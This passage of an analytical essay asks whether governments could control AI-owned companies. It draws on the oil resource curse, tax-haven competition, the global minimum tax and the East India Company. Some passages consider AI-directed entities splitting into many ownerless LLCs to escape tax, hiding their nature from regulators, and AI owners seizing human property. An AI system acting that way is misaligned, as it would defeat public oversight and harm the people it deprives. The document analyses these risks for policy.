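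Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and found that this was right only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil profits. A few foreign companies kept most of them until the 1970s, when almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized those companies' assets.

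Fairly weak states took the property of some of the world's most powerful oil companies, which is good evidence that governments can nationalise when they want to. But oil started to hinder democracy only once governments had the profits, so a government that nationalised AI-owned companies might remove the AI owner and become a rentier state.

Later work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (2017), Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Some would probably have become more democratic anyway, but after 15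 years the countries had improved by about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the trend among oil producers. They were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

Other scholars think the pattern comes mainly from the particular history of the Middle East and North Africa. Most of this research is also about whether oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic, whereas the worry about AI is that existing democracies would decay. Drago and Laine fairly reply that a state living on oil still needs human soldiers and officials, and that oil eventually runs out. These differences are a reason to expect AI to have a larger effect than oil, but they also make oil a poorer guide to the size of that effect.

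### Competition for company registrations

LoPucki argues that governments compete for company registrations, which makes it "virtually impossible" for any of them to regulate algorithmic control. If Delaware required every company to have a human owner, an AI-owned company could move its registration to Nevada or the Cayman Islands and keep the same warehouse and staff. Delaware would lose the fees. LoPucki therefore expects a race to "no meaningful regulation at all".

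LoPucki's own survey of eight jurisdictions outside the United States gives a less extreme picture. None allowed a company without members, and only two, the Cayman Islands and the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah, allowed a company with no human in any post. The other six still required a human after decades of competition. But that requirement was easy to meet, because many firms rent out nominee directors. He cites a report of two people who had each been a director of more than 4,000 companies.

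A country can also regulate what companies do on its territory, wherever they are registered. American rules require anyone who controls more than 5% of a listed company's shares to disclose their stake. LoPucki concludes that an algorithmic entity controlling a listed company would have to commit securities fraud to hide its nature.

The United States used its market in this way against bank secrecy, which governments had regarded as nearly untouchable in Switzerland. A 2010 law, FATCA, required foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Most complied, and more than 100 countries later agreed to exchange information on bank accounts automatically. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion by wealthy individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade.

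### Shifted profits and the minimum tax

Governments have had less success with companies. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved more than $600 billion to tax havens in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. They compared profits with wages. Local firms typically made 30 to 40 cents of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, but foreign-owned firms in Ireland reported about $8. Irish workers are not twenty times as productive for foreign employers, so most of that profit probably came from somewhere else. Other economists have produced lower estimates, partly because company accounts can count the same profit twice.

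Tax havens offer low rates because they gain from them, even though other countries lose far more. If a haven with a million people attracts $50 billion of profit and taxes it at 2%, it collects $1 billion, or $1,000 per person. If the companies would otherwise have paid 25% elsewhere, other countries lose $12.5 billion.

The *global minimum tax*, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, is meant to remove the haven's advantage. If a large multinational pays less than 15% in one country, another country may collect the difference. In the example, other countries could collect up to 13% of the $50 billion, or $6.5 billion. The haven might as well raise its own rate to 15% and keep the money, since the companies would pay the same total either way. The actual rules exempt some of the profit of companies that have real staff and buildings in the haven.

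Dozens of countries have adopted the 15% minimum tax, and many tax havens now charge it themselves. But the United States objected to other countries taxing its companies, and in January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt corporate groups with an American parent from the two main rules that let one country collect what another has left untaxed. These groups still owe the minimum tax in countries that charge it on local profits, and the United States has its own, different minimum tax on their foreign income.

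An AI-owned economy might also escape the minimum tax by splitting into many small companies. The tax applies only to groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue, and a group normally consists of a parent company and the companies whose accounts it combines with its own. Suppose one AI system directs a thousand ownerless LLCs with sales of €10 million each. Their combined sales are €10 billion, but the software is not a parent company, so each LLC would probably count as a separate small business. Tax officials could solve this by treating companies controlled by the same AI system as one group, but they would have to identify those companies first.

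Companies move profits to tax havens mostly by changing entries in their accounts, while their warehouses and customers stay where they are. Governments could therefore rely more on taxing land, electricity and sales, which are much harder to move abroad. The company might pass a sales tax on to its customers, including the packer, but it couldn't easily pass on a land tax, because the tax doesn't change the amount of land.

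### The East India Company

A company has taken over much of a government's work before, and later lost it. The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. It hired soldiers to protect its trading posts, then used them against Indian rulers, and won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757. Its army defeated the Mughal emperor in 1764, and the next year he gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had far more people than Britain.

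The Company used the taxes to pay its army and to buy Indian cloth for export, so Indians were in effect paying for the goods it took away. It kept collecting during a famine in 1769–70 that may have killed millions. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. The Mughal emperor never regained control of it, but the British Parliament did, in steps that took a century:

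| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the Company £1.4 million. The Regulating Act appointed a governor-general, set up a court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their letters from India |
| 1784 | Gave a government board power over the Company's political, military and tax affairs |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Made it stop trading altogether, and guaranteed its shareholders 10.5% a year |
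| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown after the Indian rebellion of 1857 |
| 1874 | Dissolved it and bought out the shareholders at twice the face value of their shares |

Parliament first gained real control over the Company because the Company ran out of money and needed a loan. The Company's charter also came up for renewal every twenty years, which gave Parliament a regular chance to demand more. Even so, when the House of Commons passed a bill in 1783 to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, the Company campaigned against it. George III pressed the House of Lords to reject the bill, and the government fell.

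An AI-owned company would lack several of the weaknesses that Parliament used against the East India Company. The Company's directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain under British law, and many wanted seats in Parliament or a respectable retirement. Parliament tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for seven years before acquitting him. It could also win the shareholders' consent by guaranteeing them an income. An ownerless company would have no shareholders to buy out and no retired governor to put on trial. If it had no debts and its registration never expired, a government would have to decide for itself when to act, probably while the company was paying a large share of the country's taxes.

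The ending was also much better for Britain than for the people the Company had ruled. Indian taxpayers paid the guaranteed dividend and the cost of buying out the shareholders, and still had no vote on who governed them. The packer might be in their position if the companies that employed her answered to a foreign government.

### Would AI owners uphold the law?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could be safe even if AI systems became far more capable than humans and didn't share human values. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares this to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner with few skills to offer her new neighbours needs them to respect her savings, not to love her. Like Arbel and colleagues, Hanson expects AI systems to defend the law they rely on in dealing with one another. If the same law protected people, AI systems that owned property would hesitate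 to weaken it by taking what people had.

A rough calculation shows why this might work. Suppose AI-controlled companies hold $900 trillion and people hold $100 trillion. If the companies seized everything people owned, they would gain $100 trillion but also set a precedent that could be used against any of them. If that precedent raised each company's chance of losing its own property by more than about 11 percentage points, the companies would lose more than they gained on average. If people held only $10 trillion of the same total, a rise of about 1 point would be enough to deter the companies. On this reasoning, people become safer as their share shrinks, because the companies would gain less by seizing it.

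The argument fails if AI owners can take human property without making their own less secure. When Henry VIII seized the monasteries' land, other landowners mostly didn't treat it as a threat to their own titles, and many of them bought the land from him. A law that applied only to human owners could separate them from AI owners just as clearly. AI owners would then respect human claims only while doing so was worth the expense of courts and police and the loss of whatever else they could have done with the land.

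Hanson's argument also applies only to what people already own, and the packer owns almost nothing. Without a wage, she would depend on a state pension or some other public income, which a government can cut without taking anyone's property.
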